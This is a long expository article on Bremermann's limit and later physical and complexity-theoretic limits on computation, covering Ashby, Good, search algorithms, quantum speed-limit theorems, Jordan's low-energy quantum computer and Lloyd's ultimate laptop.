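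In 1964 Ashby told a panel of systems theorists that "everything material stops at 10^100", a rough ceiling for the whole universe. His example, as Fischer recounts it, was a 20 × 20 array of lamps, which can show 2^400, or about 10^120, patterns. A criterion for dividing these patterns into two classes has to give a yes or no for every pattern, so there are 2^(2^400) possible criteria, and specifying an arbitrary one takes about 10^120 bits. That exceeds Ashby's ceiling, even though the array is a much coarser picture than Bremermann's.

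*Bremermann's limit* also became a heading in the index to Ashby's private journal. In 1965 he noted under it that selecting one item from more than 10^(10^47) is physically impossible. Such a selection takes about 3 × 10^47 bits, which one gram of matter could process in two seconds at Bremermann's rate. The claim in the note, taken by itself, therefore holds only for a very small machine with very little time.

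A second entry, from 1966, is about what scientists can study. Some relations among many variables break down into relations among a few of them at a time. Ashby used "cylindrance" for the number of variables that have to be considered together because no further breakdown is possible. He noted that nobody can study an arbitrary relation with a cylindrance above 270. If the variables are on-off, describing a relation with a cylindrance of 270 takes a table of 2^270, or about 2 × 10^81, entries.

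On the same page he wrote that the classic test for a cause becomes invalid in a complex system. In that test, an experimenter changes one factor and holds the others fixed. If the result also depends on 100 other on-off factors, the experimenter would have to repeat the test for all 2^100, or about 10^30, combinations of their settings. Another entry in *Volume 23 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* reads "All the maths we know has low cylindrance", which suggests that mathematics has succeeded with relations that can be broken into small pieces.

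Ashby advised systems theorists to become experts in simplification. A lock with ten dials of ten digits each shows how much work this can save. If the lock opens only when all ten digits are right and gives no other sign, a thief may need 10^10 attempts. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, the thief can solve the dials separately, and 100 attempts are enough. In aphorisms from his card index, published by the Cybernetics Society, Ashby wrote that species and brains use only "additive" methods, like the thief who listens for clicks, because there has not been time for anything else. He also wrote that people adapt by "conquering the reducible" and that "the irreducible is impregnable."

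Ashby's argument is sound for arbitrary relations, which have no pattern that would shorten their description. But some of his successors applied it to any system with many states. In 1979 M. Robinson argued that a teacher could not strictly control 30 pupils with 100 possible states each, because the class would have 10^60 states and processing them would take an Earth-sized computer. But by Bremermann's formula, a one-tonne machine could process 10^60 states in about three months at one bit each. The cyberneticist Ranulph Glanville raised the number of states per pupil to a billion, which gives the class 10^270 states, and that number is transcomputational.

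Fischer objected that controlling a system does not require going through all its states. His computer screen had about five million pixels with 30 bits each, so it could show some 10^47,000,000 different pictures. The computer could still control the screen completely, 60 times a second, because specifying one picture takes only 155 million bits. Similarly, a practised player solves a Rubik's Cube in well under 100 moves, even though going through all its positions at one per second would take about 100 times the age of the universe.

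### Good's ultraintelligent machine

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

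Good set no physical limit on this process. He cited Ashby but not Bremermann, and he discussed hardware as a matter of engineering and price. He expected large computers to reach a billion pulses per second by 1980, roughly a million times the rate of a single neuron. But the cerebral cortex has about five billion neurons working in parallel, and at a thousand pulses per second each, they would produce 5,000 times as many pulses as a computer that handles one at a time. Good concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", and he imagined a very large artificial neural network, perhaps connected by tiny radio transmitters.

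He was not certain of this, because neurons are unreliable and some of the brain's activity must be redundant. A machine made of reliable components might need far fewer operations. He estimated that simulating all the neurons of a brain would cost ten dollars per neuron, or a hundred billion dollars in total. He doubted that anyone would provide more than about 100 million pounds, a billionth of what he thought the machine might be worth.

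Bremermann's limit has no practical bearing on a machine of this size. By these figures, the cortex produces 5 × 10^12 pulses per second, while the limit for a single gram is about 10^47 bits per second. An intelligence explosion would have to stop at some physical limit, but this one is too high to rule out machines far beyond the human brain.

Good also described how a machine could avoid handling every combination by storing what statements mean. He supposed that people can express each proposition in 100 different statements, a number he called a pure guess. A machine that stores associations between statements would then need 10,000 links to connect two propositions, while a machine that stores meanings would need a single link.

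### Finding an answer without trying everything

Bremermann's limit applies to brains as well as computers. Since people play chess and recognize patterns, these tasks cannot require processing more than 10^93 bits. Exhaustive search does require more than that, but the limit doesn't rule out a task if another method needs less.

Sorting is a simple case. A list of 100 names has 100!, or about 9 × 10^157, possible orders, so a program that tried them one by one until it found the alphabetical one would face a transcomputational problem. The usual method, merge sort, sorts short pieces of the list and combines them into longer ones, using at most 573 comparisons. A few hundred comparisons are enough because a well-chosen one rules out about half of the orders still possible. In Ashby's terms, selecting one order from 9 × 10^157 takes only 525 bits.

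Bremermann himself discussed a harder case, linear programming. The task is to find the cheapest combination of quantities that satisfies a set of constraints, such as the cheapest animal feed that contains enough of each nutrient. The permitted combinations form a many-sided solid without dents, and if there is a cheapest combination, one of the corners has that cost. With 200 quantities and 200 constraints, there can be about 10^119 candidate corners. George Dantzig's simplex method starts at one corner and keeps moving to a cheaper neighbouring corner until there is none. Because the solid has no dents, a corner with no cheaper neighbour has the lowest cost overall. The method usually takes a few hundred moves for a problem of this size.

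Bremermann knew that the simplex method could solve linear programming problems, and he used such problems to test his own method of mating trial solutions. The program came close to the answer within seconds when there were four variables, but it got stuck with eight because the whole population of solutions drifted to one side of the solid containing the allowed solutions. The limit on computing speed did not cause this failure, since the number of possibilities was small in both cases.

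Even the chip with 309 inputs may be easy to check. One such circuit adds two 154-bit numbers and an incoming carry, and its output shows whether the sum overflows. An engineer who can see the design can check it stage by stage. Each of the 154 stages has three inputs and therefore eight cases, so the engineer has to check 1,232 cases and the connections between stages. If the chip is a sealed box that could contain any circuit, the original argument holds, because the chip might give the right answer for every input but one, and only a test of that input would reveal the error.

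### Growth rates instead of a fixed number

About ten years after Bremermann's paper, computer scientists developed a theory of which problems have shortcuts. It classifies problems by how the number of steps needed to solve them grows with n, the length of the input. A yes-or-no problem is in the class P, and counts as tractable, if some method always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The class NP, which includes P, contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" within the same kind of limit.

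Stephen Cook (in 1971) and Leonid Levin independently found problems in NP that are as hard as any other in the class. One of these NP-complete problems is to decide whether any setting of a circuit's inputs turns its output on. A fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most experts believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

Classifying methods by how fast their step counts grow does not depend on the number 10^93. A method that takes n^50 steps counts as fast, even though an input of length 100 would need 10^100 steps. An exponential method that takes 1.01^n steps needs only about 21,000 when n = 1,000. Chess on an ordinary board has no growth rate because the board has a fixed size, but Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who wins takes exponentially growing effort on larger and larger boards. These results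 also describe the worst case. Programs for the circuit problem routinely solve industrial examples with more than a million variables, because real designs have a regular structure that the programs can use.

The theoretical computer scientists Richard Lipton and Kenneth Regan discussed Bremermann's argument in *Transcomputational Problems*. They admired him for seeing the difficulty of exhaustive search so early, but thought that his limit "is not a limit" for problem solving. A better algorithm can bring a problem within the limit. Checking whether a 200-digit number is prime by trying possible divisors might take up to 10^100 divisions, but modern tests take a fraction of a second. A user may also accept an answer that is close to the best, or need to solve only special cases, such as networks that can be drawn without crossing lines.

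Lipton and Regan also pointed out that Bremermann had not considered quantum computers. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum method that searches N possibilities in about √N steps. For the 309-input chip, it would take roughly 3 × 10^46 steps instead of 10^93, which is still too many to carry out in practice.

A theorem by Larry Stockmeyer, which Lipton and Regan describe, comes closer to proving what Bremermann had in mind. It concerns a certain class of logical formulas short enough to fit into eight lines of text. Any circuit that correctly decides all of them must have more gates than there are atoms in the observable universe. The theorem covers every possible circuit design, whereas Bremermann's argument covers only exhaustive search. Lipton and Regan add that a small program might still solve every such formula that anyone will ever write down, since people can write down only a tiny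 fraction of them.

### Chess, Go, pictures and proofs

Bremermann's first example, chess, is not transcomputational. The figure of 10^120 counts sequences of moves, and many sequences lead to the same position. John Tromp estimates that there are only about 5 × 10^44 legal positions. A program could in principle work backwards from the checkmates and label each position as won, lost or drawn. Processing 1,000 bits per position would take one gram of matter about four seconds at Bremermann's limit, though storing the labels would be a separate difficulty. No real computer can do this, and nobody knows the result of perfect play.

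Playing chess better than any person takes much less computation. David Silver and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2018 that AlphaZero, a program trained by playing against itself, examined about 60,000 positions per second, or about 650 million in three hours. Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, examined 60 million per second. AlphaZero won 155 of their 1,000 games and lost 6. Its neural network estimated which moves were promising, so the search could ignore nearly all the others.

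Go has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, so a table of them all would be transcomputational. In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero for three days on 4.9 million games against itself, with 1,600 simulated continuations for each move. It then won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol the year before.

The number of possible pictures never mattered much in image recognition. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each can be on or off, the eye can send the brain about 10^300,000 patterns, yet people recognize a face in a fraction of a second. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network on 1.2 million photographs. In a contest with 1,000 categories, its five best guesses missed the correct category for 15.3 percent of the test pictures, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. The network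 had to learn features that photographs share, such as edges and textures. Most possible pictures are meaningless noise that it would never have to classify.

AI systems also produced new results in mathematics in 2025 and 2026. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, keeps a population of programs, has a language model modify the better ones, and tests the results. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best previous method that also extends to larger matrices dates from 1969 and needs 49. Describing such a method takes 2,304 numbers, so even if each could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^1,099 candidates. According to its developers, AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of language-model samples per problem. It is an evolutionary method, like the one that failed for Bremermann at eight variables. In January 2026, OpenAI's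 GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes computer-checkable proofs, settled an open question about factorials from a list of Paul Erdős's problems.

These results agree with what Bremermann wrote, since each relied on the kind of refinement he had asked for. They refute the stronger claim that a machine cannot perform any task with more than 10^93 possibilities.

They also show that he underestimated the value of speed. The 2012 image network ran for five to six days on two graphics processors, which could have performed at most about 1.6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations in that time. An IBM 7090, one of the fast computers of 1962, performed about 100,000 operations per second and would have needed up to half a million years.

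## The error in the uncertainty argument and the theorems that replaced it

Bremermann's derivation depends on the claim that a receiver with only a time Δt to make a measurement cannot distinguish two energies closer together than h/Δt. Without this limit, a machine could divide its energy, mc², into any number of markers and read them all at once. The claim is false. In 1961, a year before Bremermann's paper came out, the physicists Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm described a way to measure an energy to any accuracy in an arbitrarily short time.

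Physicists later proved a theorem that gives a very similar number, but it limits how fast a physical system can change, not how fast someone can measure it.

### Measuring an energy quickly

The uncertainty relation for position and momentum follows from the mathematics of quantum theory, which treats both as observables of the particle. Time, by contrast, is only the reading of an external clock. According to *Quantum speed limits*, Heisenberg at first supported the energy-time relation only with plausibility arguments, and Einstein soon attacked it with a thought experiment. In the experiment, a clock opens a shutter in a box of light for a very short and precisely known time. Weighing the box before and after gives the energy that escaped, since E = mc². Niels Bohr replied that the weighing moves the clock in the Earth's gravitational field, which makes its reading uncertain. But his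 reply used gravity to defend a rule that is supposed to hold in quantum theory without gravity.

Aharonov and Bohm's example is simpler. A free particle has momentum p and energy p²/2m, so measuring its momentum also measures its energy. A second particle serves as the pointer of the measuring device. For a time Δt, the experimenter switches on an interaction with energy

g · y · p,

where y is the pointer's position and g is the strength of the interaction. This leaves p unchanged but changes the pointer's momentum by an amount of size g · p · Δt. If the experimenter knows the pointer's momentum to within δ, the result gives p to within about δ/(gΔt). To finish in a thousandth of the time, the experimenter makes the interaction a thousand times stronger and gets the same accuracy. Quantum theory sets no maximum for g, so the product ΔE · Δt can be as small as the experimenter wants.

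The example assumes that the experimenter knows how the particle's energy depends on its momentum. Aharonov, Serge Massar and Sandu Popescu showed in 2002 that if this dependence is unknown, measuring the energy does take a time of about ħ/ΔE. This result does not support Bremermann's argument, because the designer of a computer knows how its markers work.

The need for a very strong interaction is more relevant to Bremermann, because he included the measuring apparatus in the machine's mass and a strong interaction may need a lot of energy. Adding up that energy might restore a limit, but his argument doesn't include that calculation.

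Lloyd calls the measurement interpretation a fallacy that Aharonov and Bohm "put to rest", but Bremermann's argument still appears in later work. In *Non-uniform magnetic field as a booster for quantum speed limit* (2022), Aggarwal, Banerjee and colleagues describe how Bremermann combined Shannon's formula with the energy-time uncertainty principle, then use a later version of the bound to study electrons in magnetic fields. *The Search for Technosignatures* still listed the limit in 2026.

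### How long a state needs to change

Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm had published a sound version of the energy-time relation in Moscow in 1945. They asked how quickly a system changes when nobody is measuring it. For any measurable quantity A, quantum theory requires that

ΔE · ΔA ≥ (ħ/2) × (the rate at which the average of A changes).

A system whose properties change quickly must therefore have a large spread in energy, and a system with no spread in energy does not change.

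The quantity of interest here is the probability P that a test would still find the system in its starting state. The spread that goes with it is √(P(1 − P)), so P can fall at a rate of at most

(2ΔE/ħ) · √(P(1 − P)).

It helps to write P as cos²θ, where the angle θ starts at zero. The rule then becomes very simple: θ can grow at a rate of at most ΔE/ħ. When θ reaches a quarter turn, P is zero, and a single measurement can tell the new state from the old one with certainty. Physicists call two such states orthogonal. The quarter turn, π/2, takes a time of at least

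t ≥ πħ/2ΔE = h/4ΔE.

This was the first quantum speed limit, a theorem about the minimum time a system needs to reach an orthogonal state. Δt is now the time the system needs to change, and the proof does not involve a measuring device.

The 1945 theorem could not simply replace Bremermann's faulty step, because it uses the spread in energy, ΔE, and he needed a limit based on the energy itself. The spread can be very large even when the average is small, for example if a system almost always has an energy near zero but has a tiny chance of a very high one. As the spread grows, the minimum time h/4ΔE shrinks towards zero, so the theorem sets no maximum speed for a machine with a given average energy.

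### What a signal can carry

Lloyd reports that communication theorists also criticized Bremermann for neglecting nonlinear effects in communication and states that share the same energy. A photon, for example, can have either of two polarizations with the same energy, so a receiver can read a bit from it without distinguishing energy levels. In 1982 David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, went further and argued that quantum physics sets no fundamental limit on the rate of information processing.

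The accepted formula for a quantum channel also looked different from Bremermann's. Consider a single channel that carries frequencies from zero up to f. It offers roughly f opportunities per second to send a bit, and a quantum at the top frequency has energy hf, so using them all takes a power of about hf². To double the bit rate, the sender needs twice as many quanta per second, each with twice the energy on average. That takes four times the power. D. S. Lebedev and Levitin worked out the exact capacity in 1963, and Pendry derived it independently for a channel without noise:

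√(πP/3ħ) · log₂ e bits per second,

where P is now the power. One milliwatt can carry at most about 4.5 × 10^15 bits per second through one such channel. The speed of the carrier makes no difference. Sound can carry as much information as light for the same power, because its quanta travel more slowly but have proportionately less energy.

Lebedev and Levitin's version also covers thermal noise. By their formula, sending R bits per second at temperature T takes at least

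(kT + (3ħR/π) · ln 2) · ln 2

of energy per bit. The first term is the familiar kT ln 2, and the second grows with the speed. At room temperature the second overtakes the first at about 6 × 10^13 bits per second.

The rate that grows with the square root of power describes a steady stream, while Bekenstein and Schiffer found that Bremermann's formula, in which the rate grows in proportion to energy, is more useful for a short burst. The two therefore don't contradict each other. In their proof, Bekenstein and Schiffer count the possible signals. A burst of duration τ can contain quanta with energies of 1, 2, 3 and so on, in units of h/τ. Each collection of quanta whose total energy is at most N units is a possible signal.

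Ordered lists of quanta are the easiest to count first. There are 2^(n−1) ordered lists that add up to exactly n units. Adding these for every n from 1 to N, plus one for the empty signal, gives 2^N, so the burst carries at most N bits. Since N is Eτ/h, the rate is at most E/h bits per second, which is Bremermann's ratio.

This overcounts, because the quanta have no order: a list of 1 and then 2 is the same signal as 2 and then 1. Counting each collection only once gives these results:

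| Energy budget N | Distinct signals | Bits carried |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 139 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 1.6 × 10^9 | 31 |
| 10,000 | about 3 × 10^108 | 360 |

A burst of a few bits comes close to the linear limit of N bits. For larger N, the number of bits grows only with the square root of N, in agreement with Lebedev and Levitin's formula. So both laws come from the same set of signals. To stay near the linear limit, a machine has to divide its energy among many small parallel signals, much as Bremermann had advised for markers.

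The linear limit also requires a fixed ceiling on the energy. Suppose a receiver knows when to expect a signal, and the sender transmits one quantum in only one time slot out of every thousand, chosen at random. An empty slot takes no energy but still carries information. On average, each slot carries 0.0114 bit and uses a thousandth of a quantum, or 11 bits per quantum. The number of bits per quantum rises without limit as the signals become rarer, so no limit proportional to the average energy can hold for signals of this kind.

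Bekenstein and Schiffer concluded in 1990 that Bremermann's work had been "vindicated to some extent", since other arguments supported his linear limit. Their result concerns communication. They left out limits on computing because they thought nobody yet understood well enough how an elementary step of computation relates to sending or storing a bit.

### The Margolus–Levitin theorem

In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), Margolus and Levitin gave a short proof of a speed limit that depends on the average energy. This limit filled the gap that Mandelstam and Tamm had left.

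Suppose a system's possible energies are E₁, E₂ and so on, measured from its lowest level, and that it has them with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. The average energy E is the sum of all the p_n · E_n. In quantum theory each energy comes with a phase, which one can picture as the hand of a clock. After a time t, the hand for energy E_n has turned through an angle of E_n t/ħ, so high energies have fast hands. Give each hand a length of p_n and place them end to end. The system has reached a state orthogonal to its starting state when the hands cancel exactly, which means that

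Σ p_n cos(E_n t/ħ) = 0 and Σ p_n sin(E_n t/ħ) = 0.

The proof uses an inequality that holds for every x from zero upwards:

cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x).

The two sides are equal only at x = 0 and x = π. Now put x = E_n t/ħ, multiply by p_n and add up the results for all the energies. Because the probabilities add up to one, this gives

Σ p_n cos(E_n t/ħ) ≥ 1 − (2/π)(Et/ħ) − (2/π) Σ p_n sin(E_n t/ħ).

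When the system reaches an orthogonal state, both sums are zero. All that remains is 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ, and therefore

t ≥ πħ/2E = h/4E.

A system can reach this limit if it is in a superposition of two states, with energies zero and 2E, that are equally probable. The phase of the zero-energy state stays fixed while the phase of the other makes half a turn in exactly h/4E. The two states' contributions to the overlap with the starting state then cancel.

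The Margolus–Levitin theorem matters most when the energy spread is large. For example, a system might have four levels at 0, 1, 10,000 and 10,001 units of energy, with a total probability of 1 in 20,000 for the upper pair and equal probabilities within each pair. Its average energy is one unit, but its spread is about 71. It first reaches an orthogonal state after a time h/2, with h in the same units. The Mandelstam–Tamm limit allows a time 141 times shorter, while the Margolus–Levitin limit is within a factor of two of the actual time.

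A system that swings back and forth between two states can change 4E/h times per second. A computer, though, has to pass through a long sequence of different states, and Margolus and Levitin showed that this halves the rate. For a cycle of N states, all orthogonal to one another, each step takes an average of at least

((N − 1)/N) · h/2E.

With two states, the minimum time per change is again h/4E, and for long cycles it approaches h/2E. The maximum rate for long cycles is therefore 2E/h changes per second, or about 3 × 10^33 for each joule. If the energy is divided among independent parts, their maximum rates add up to the same total, so parallel machines have no advantage by this measure.

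Not every change of state is useful. An atom flying past an observer occupies one distinct position after another without computing anything. Margolus and Levitin therefore proposed counting only the changes that an observer moving with the system would see.

### From one gram to one electronvolt

If all the energy in a gram of matter counts, the new theorem gives a limit of 4mc²/h, or 5.4 × 10^47 changes per second, which is four times Bremermann's 1.36 × 10^47 bits per second. For long sequences of changes, the limit is 2.7 × 10^47. Bremermann's estimate had the right order of magnitude, but his argument for it was wrong. His revised figure of 5.1 × 10^47 is closer to 5.4 × 10^47 only by coincidence, because the revision came from a logarithm in Shannon's formula.

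Bremermann also used all of mc² as the energy, whereas the energy in the theorem is measured from the lowest level the system can reach. Margolus and Levitin add that if something prevents the system from going below a certain energy, the measurement should start there. As far as anyone has observed, ordinary matter cannot turn its protons and neutrons into pure energy. Even cold hydrogen, which could in principle fuse into iron, has only about 0.9 percent of its mc² available above that minimum. This lowers the limit for a gram of hydrogen to about 5 × 10^45 changes per second.

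A more realistic amount of energy for one switch is an electronvolt, which is typical of electrons in atoms and molecules. The shortest possible time for a change is

h/4E = 6.6 × 10^-34 / (4 × 1.6 × 10^-19) ≈ 10^-15 second,

so a one-electronvolt switch could change at most about 10^15 times per second. A processor running at 5 gigahertz has 5 × 10^9 clock cycles per second, some 200,000 times fewer. (Bekenstein and Schiffer's formula for signals gives 2.4 × 10^14 bits per second for the same energy. They printed 3.8 × 10^13, apparently after dividing by 2π once too often.)

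Real transistors use more than one electronvolt. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) estimates that a transistor of the 5-nanometre generation turns about 10^-16 joule into heat for each logical operation, which is more than 600 electronvolts. At that energy, the theorem would allow 6 × 10^17 changes per second, about 120 million times the processor's clock rate. The clock rate is limited mainly by heat and the time it takes to charge wires.

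Quantum computers come much closer to the limit. Reilly and Lloyd point out that a quantum gate can work exactly at the limit if E is only the energy of the interaction that drives the gate. *Energy Inference of Black-Box Quantum Computers Using Quantum Speed Limit* (2025) proposes using the limit to estimate the energy inside a quantum computer from the speed of its fastest gates. For example, a gate that flips a qubit in 20 nanoseconds needs an average energy of at least 5 × 10^-8 electronvolt.

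### Testing both limits on an atom

Because both speed limits apply, the minimum time is the larger of h/4E and h/4ΔE. In *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, Levitin and Toffoli (2009) proved that only one kind of state can reach this combined limit, the equal mixture of two energy levels described above, for which E and ΔE are the same. Many physicists had assumed that a system could always reach it. When E and ΔE differ, a suitable state can come arbitrarily close to the limit without reaching it. Levitin and Toffoli also found a limit based on the system's highest possible energy, E_max, by proving that no change takes less than h/2E_max.

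In Physics Today's *The ultimate speed limit for computers* (2009), Levitin used this to estimate that computers would reach the quantum limit in 75 to 80 years if Moore's law continued. The article puts the remaining gap at a factor of 10^16 for the same energy. Closing it would take 53 doublings, or 80 years at one doubling every 18 months. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the estimate extremely optimistic and doubted that Moore's law would last more than another 20 years.

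Earlier experiments had tested the speed limits only on systems with two energy levels, where the two limits coincide. Ness, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *Observing crossover between quantum speed limits*, tested both on atoms with many levels. They held each atom in one of a row of laser-light traps 433 nanometres apart, then suddenly shifted the trap sideways. The atom began to slide towards the new centre, as a marble does when someone moves the bowl. They measured how quickly the atom's quantum state became different from its starting state.

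To measure this, the team needed a copy of the starting state for comparison. A 45-nanosecond laser pulse put the atom into a combination of two internal states. Only one of these was affected by the shifted trap, so the atom was in effect sliding and staying put at the same time. A second pulse made the two versions interfere. The strength of the interference showed how much they still overlapped, and its early changes gave E and ΔE. The team averaged over about 20 atoms at a time to collect data faster.

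They tried 34 combinations of trap shift and starting state, and all the results were consistent with both limits. In most cases only the Mandelstam–Tamm limit mattered. After small shifts of 17 and 35 nanometres, the Mandelstam–Tamm limit was stricter at first and the Margolus–Levitin limit was stricter later. This change happens when E is smaller than ΔE, and it no longer occurred after a shift of 69 nanometres.

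The atoms also changed almost as fast as the theory permits. For most settings, the state had moved about 5 percent less than the Mandelstam–Tamm limit allows after half the minimum period. The experiment confirms that the limits are relevant to systems with many levels, but the atom was sliding in a trap and did not carry out a calculation.

### Computing without changing much

A limit on changes of state implies a limit on computing only if every logical operation needs at least one change to an orthogonal state. Lloyd and many others assumed this, but Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, designed a quantum computer for which it is false. The assumption had seemed safe because flipping a bit from 0 to 1 is such a change.

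Jordan started from a design that Richard Feynman published in 1985. It has a row of clock qubits, one for each step of the program, alongside the qubits that hold the data. Exactly one clock qubit is 1, and the rest are 0. When the 1 hops forward one position, the interaction between the qubits applies the next gate to the data, and when it hops back, the interaction undoes that gate. The machine runs without outside control because the 1 travels along the row like a free particle.

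A quantum particle does not need a definite position, so Jordan could spread the 1 over a stretch of the row about as long as the program. This spread would normally mean starting with part of the program already done, so he added idle steps at both ends. At the start, the 1 is spread entirely over the idle steps before the first gate. At the end, most of it is beyond the last gate, where the answer is complete. In between, the spread-out 1 overlaps heavily with where it was a moment earlier, so the state of the whole machine changes slowly. The machine passes through only about three orthogonal states during the run, however many gates the program has.

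A broad, slow wave also has very little energy. In Jordan's worked example, a program of G gates has 2G idle steps on either side, and a measurement at the end finds the finished answer with a probability of at least 88 percent. The average energy times the running time is 72ħ for any G. By the Margolus–Levitin theorem, the machine can change to an orthogonal state at most 46 times during such a run, even if it applies a million gates.

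The gates stay in order even though, by the uncertainty relation, a machine with so sharp an energy must have very uncertain timing for each gate. The order survives because the timing uncertainties are all linked, much as a passenger may have no idea when a delayed train will arrive but still know the order of the stations.

"Fast" here means fast relative to the energy. With interactions of fixed strength, the running time grows with the square of G, so longer programs run at fewer gates per second, but the energy falls even faster than the speed. Jordan also gave a second version whose speed stays constant as programs get longer, while its energy spread shrinks in proportion to 1/G. Its average energy stays well above the lowest level, so it escapes only the Mandelstam–Tamm limit.

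The interactions in the design are physically reasonable. Each involves at most four qubits, and Jordan found a way to lay out the machine on a flat surface so that only nearby qubits interact. The main difficulty is noise. The spread-out 1 has to remain undisturbed along the whole row, and Jordan knew of no proof that error correction could protect a machine that runs on so little energy. He also left open whether gates per second could increase without limit if both the energy and the strength of the interactions stay fixed.

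The design also does not show that a gram of matter could exceed 4mc²/h. In the worked example, the machine needs about five clock qubits per gate, and the rest energy of whatever material they are made of is far greater than the energy of the moving wave. Jordan's result means that deriving a limit on computing from the speed-limit theorems requires an extra assumption about how computers work.

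Later work has continued to use the energy limit. *Quantum Frequential Computing* (2024) treats it as an upper bound, points out that a useful computer must do much more than pass through orthogonal states at the right moments, and offers a proof that a universal computer could run at such a rate. Reilly and Lloyd still gave 2Et/πħ, or 4Et/h, as the maximum number of logical operations in a time t. This is correct if an operation means a full flip of a bit to a distinguishable state. The gates in Jordan's machine do not each move the whole machine to a distinguishable state, so the formula does not limit how many gates the machine can apply.

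Jordan doubted that the universe permits unlimited computing speed, and suggested that the speed of light and a maximum density of qubits could restore a limit. A gate on two neighbouring qubits would then take at least as long as light takes to travel between them. If each atom in a piece of silicon held one qubit, neighbours would be about 0.235 nanometre apart, which light crosses in 8 × 10^-19 second. A gram of silicon has 2 × 10^22 atoms, which form 10^22 pairs, so it could apply at most about 10^40 two-qubit gates per second. This is about one ten-millionth of Bremermann's limit, but like Bledsoe's shortest access time, it depends on the density of ordinary matter.

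## The largest possible computers: one kilogram, a black hole, the universe

Jordan's last estimate and Bledsoe's shortest access time both depend on the density of ordinary matter, but an atomic nucleus is far denser. To find limits that hold at any density, physicists used gravity, which restricts how tightly matter can be packed, and thermodynamics, which relates energy to memory and heat.

### How much a kilogram can store

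Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on memory while he was working on black holes. In the 1970s he had argued that a black hole has entropy in proportion to its surface area. Otherwise, anyone could make the total entropy of the world fall by dropping a hot object into a hole, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. The hole must therefore gain at least as much entropy as the object takes in with it. How much the hole gains depends on the object's energy and size, so those two quantities must limit the object's own entropy. Bekenstein imagined lowering the object gently to the edge, so that the hole grows as little as possible. In 1981 he published the resulting bound for a system of energy E inside a sphere of radius R:

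2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits.

A one-litre sphere has a radius of 6.2 centimetres. If it contains one kilogram, with an energy mc² of 9 × 10^16 joules, the bound is 1.6 × 10^42 bits.

The gravitational constant does not appear in the formula, although the argument relies on a black hole. Bekenstein and Schiffer describe the bound as a conjecture later supported by quantum and statistical arguments that do not involve gravity. Horacio Casini proved a version of it in quantum field theory in 2008. Bekenstein and Schiffer add that the bound leads to a speed limit like Bremermann's. Information takes a time of at least 2R/c to cross the sphere, and dividing the bound by this time cancels the radius and leaves about 28E/h bits per second.

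### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

In 2000 Lloyd calculated what an "ultimate laptop", a computer of one kilogram and one litre limited only by the laws of physics, could do. If all its energy, mc², goes into computation, the Margolus–Levitin theorem gives a maximum speed of 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

For the memory, Lloyd needed the largest number of states that a kilogram can have in a litre. He estimated this by turning all the matter into radiation. Thermal radiation in a volume V at temperature T has an energy of

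(π²/15) · V · (kT)⁴ / (ħc)³.

Setting this equal to mc² gives a temperature of 5.9 × 10^8 kelvin, nearly 40 times that of the Sun's centre. The entropy of the radiation is 4E/3T, or 2.0 × 10^8 joules per kelvin, and dividing by k ln 2 converts it to 2.1 × 10^31 bits. This is 75 billion times less than the Bekenstein bound allows. Lloyd counted only photons, but including other particles would add little memory, since even 10,000 times as many kinds of radiation would increase it only tenfold.

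A kilogram of matter that turns into radiation releases as much energy as 21 megatons of TNT. Lloyd compared the laptop's memory to "a little piece of the Big Bang". The laptop would have to hold the radiation in a litre, withstand a pressure more than a thousand times that at the Sun's centre, and control every photon as the program requires.

The formulas for radiation are well tested, but no known device can use its whole rest mass as working energy. Nuclear fission converts about a thousandth of its fuel's mass into energy. Annihilating matter with antimatter would convert nearly all of the mass, but half the laptop would have to be antimatter, and physicists have made less than a millionth of a gram. Lloyd assumed that protons and neutrons could disappear because black holes might form inside the computer and evaporate, a process nobody has observed.

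He also gave a figure for ordinary matter. A kilogram has about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stores one bit and the electric forces between atoms flip it 10^15 times per second, the total is 10^40 operations per second. Getting data in and out would be a problem, because reading just 10^23 bits at 10^12 bits per second would take about 3,000 years.

### Errors have to leave through the surface

Every error adds an unwanted bit to the laptop. Error correction can find the bit, but erasing it releases heat, by Landauer's limit. The heat can leave only through the surface, which limits how many errors the laptop can correct per second.

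Lloyd assumed that the laptop sheds its errors as thermal radiation at the temperature of its memory. The calculation goes as follows:

- A surface at 5.9 × 10^8 kelvin radiates 6.7 × 10^27 watts per square metre.
- Each erased bit takes away kT ln 2, which is 5.6 × 10^-15 joule at this temperature, so a square metre can get rid of 1.2 × 10^42 bits per second.
- A cube of one litre has a surface of 0.06 square metre, which makes 7.2 × 10^40 bits per second.
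- Dividing by 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second leaves room for about 1.3 errors in 10^10 operations.

(Lloyd printed a rate per square metre six times higher and a surface six times smaller, so his result is the same.) Von Neumann's excellent telephone relay, which failed once in 10^9 operations, would be too unreliable.

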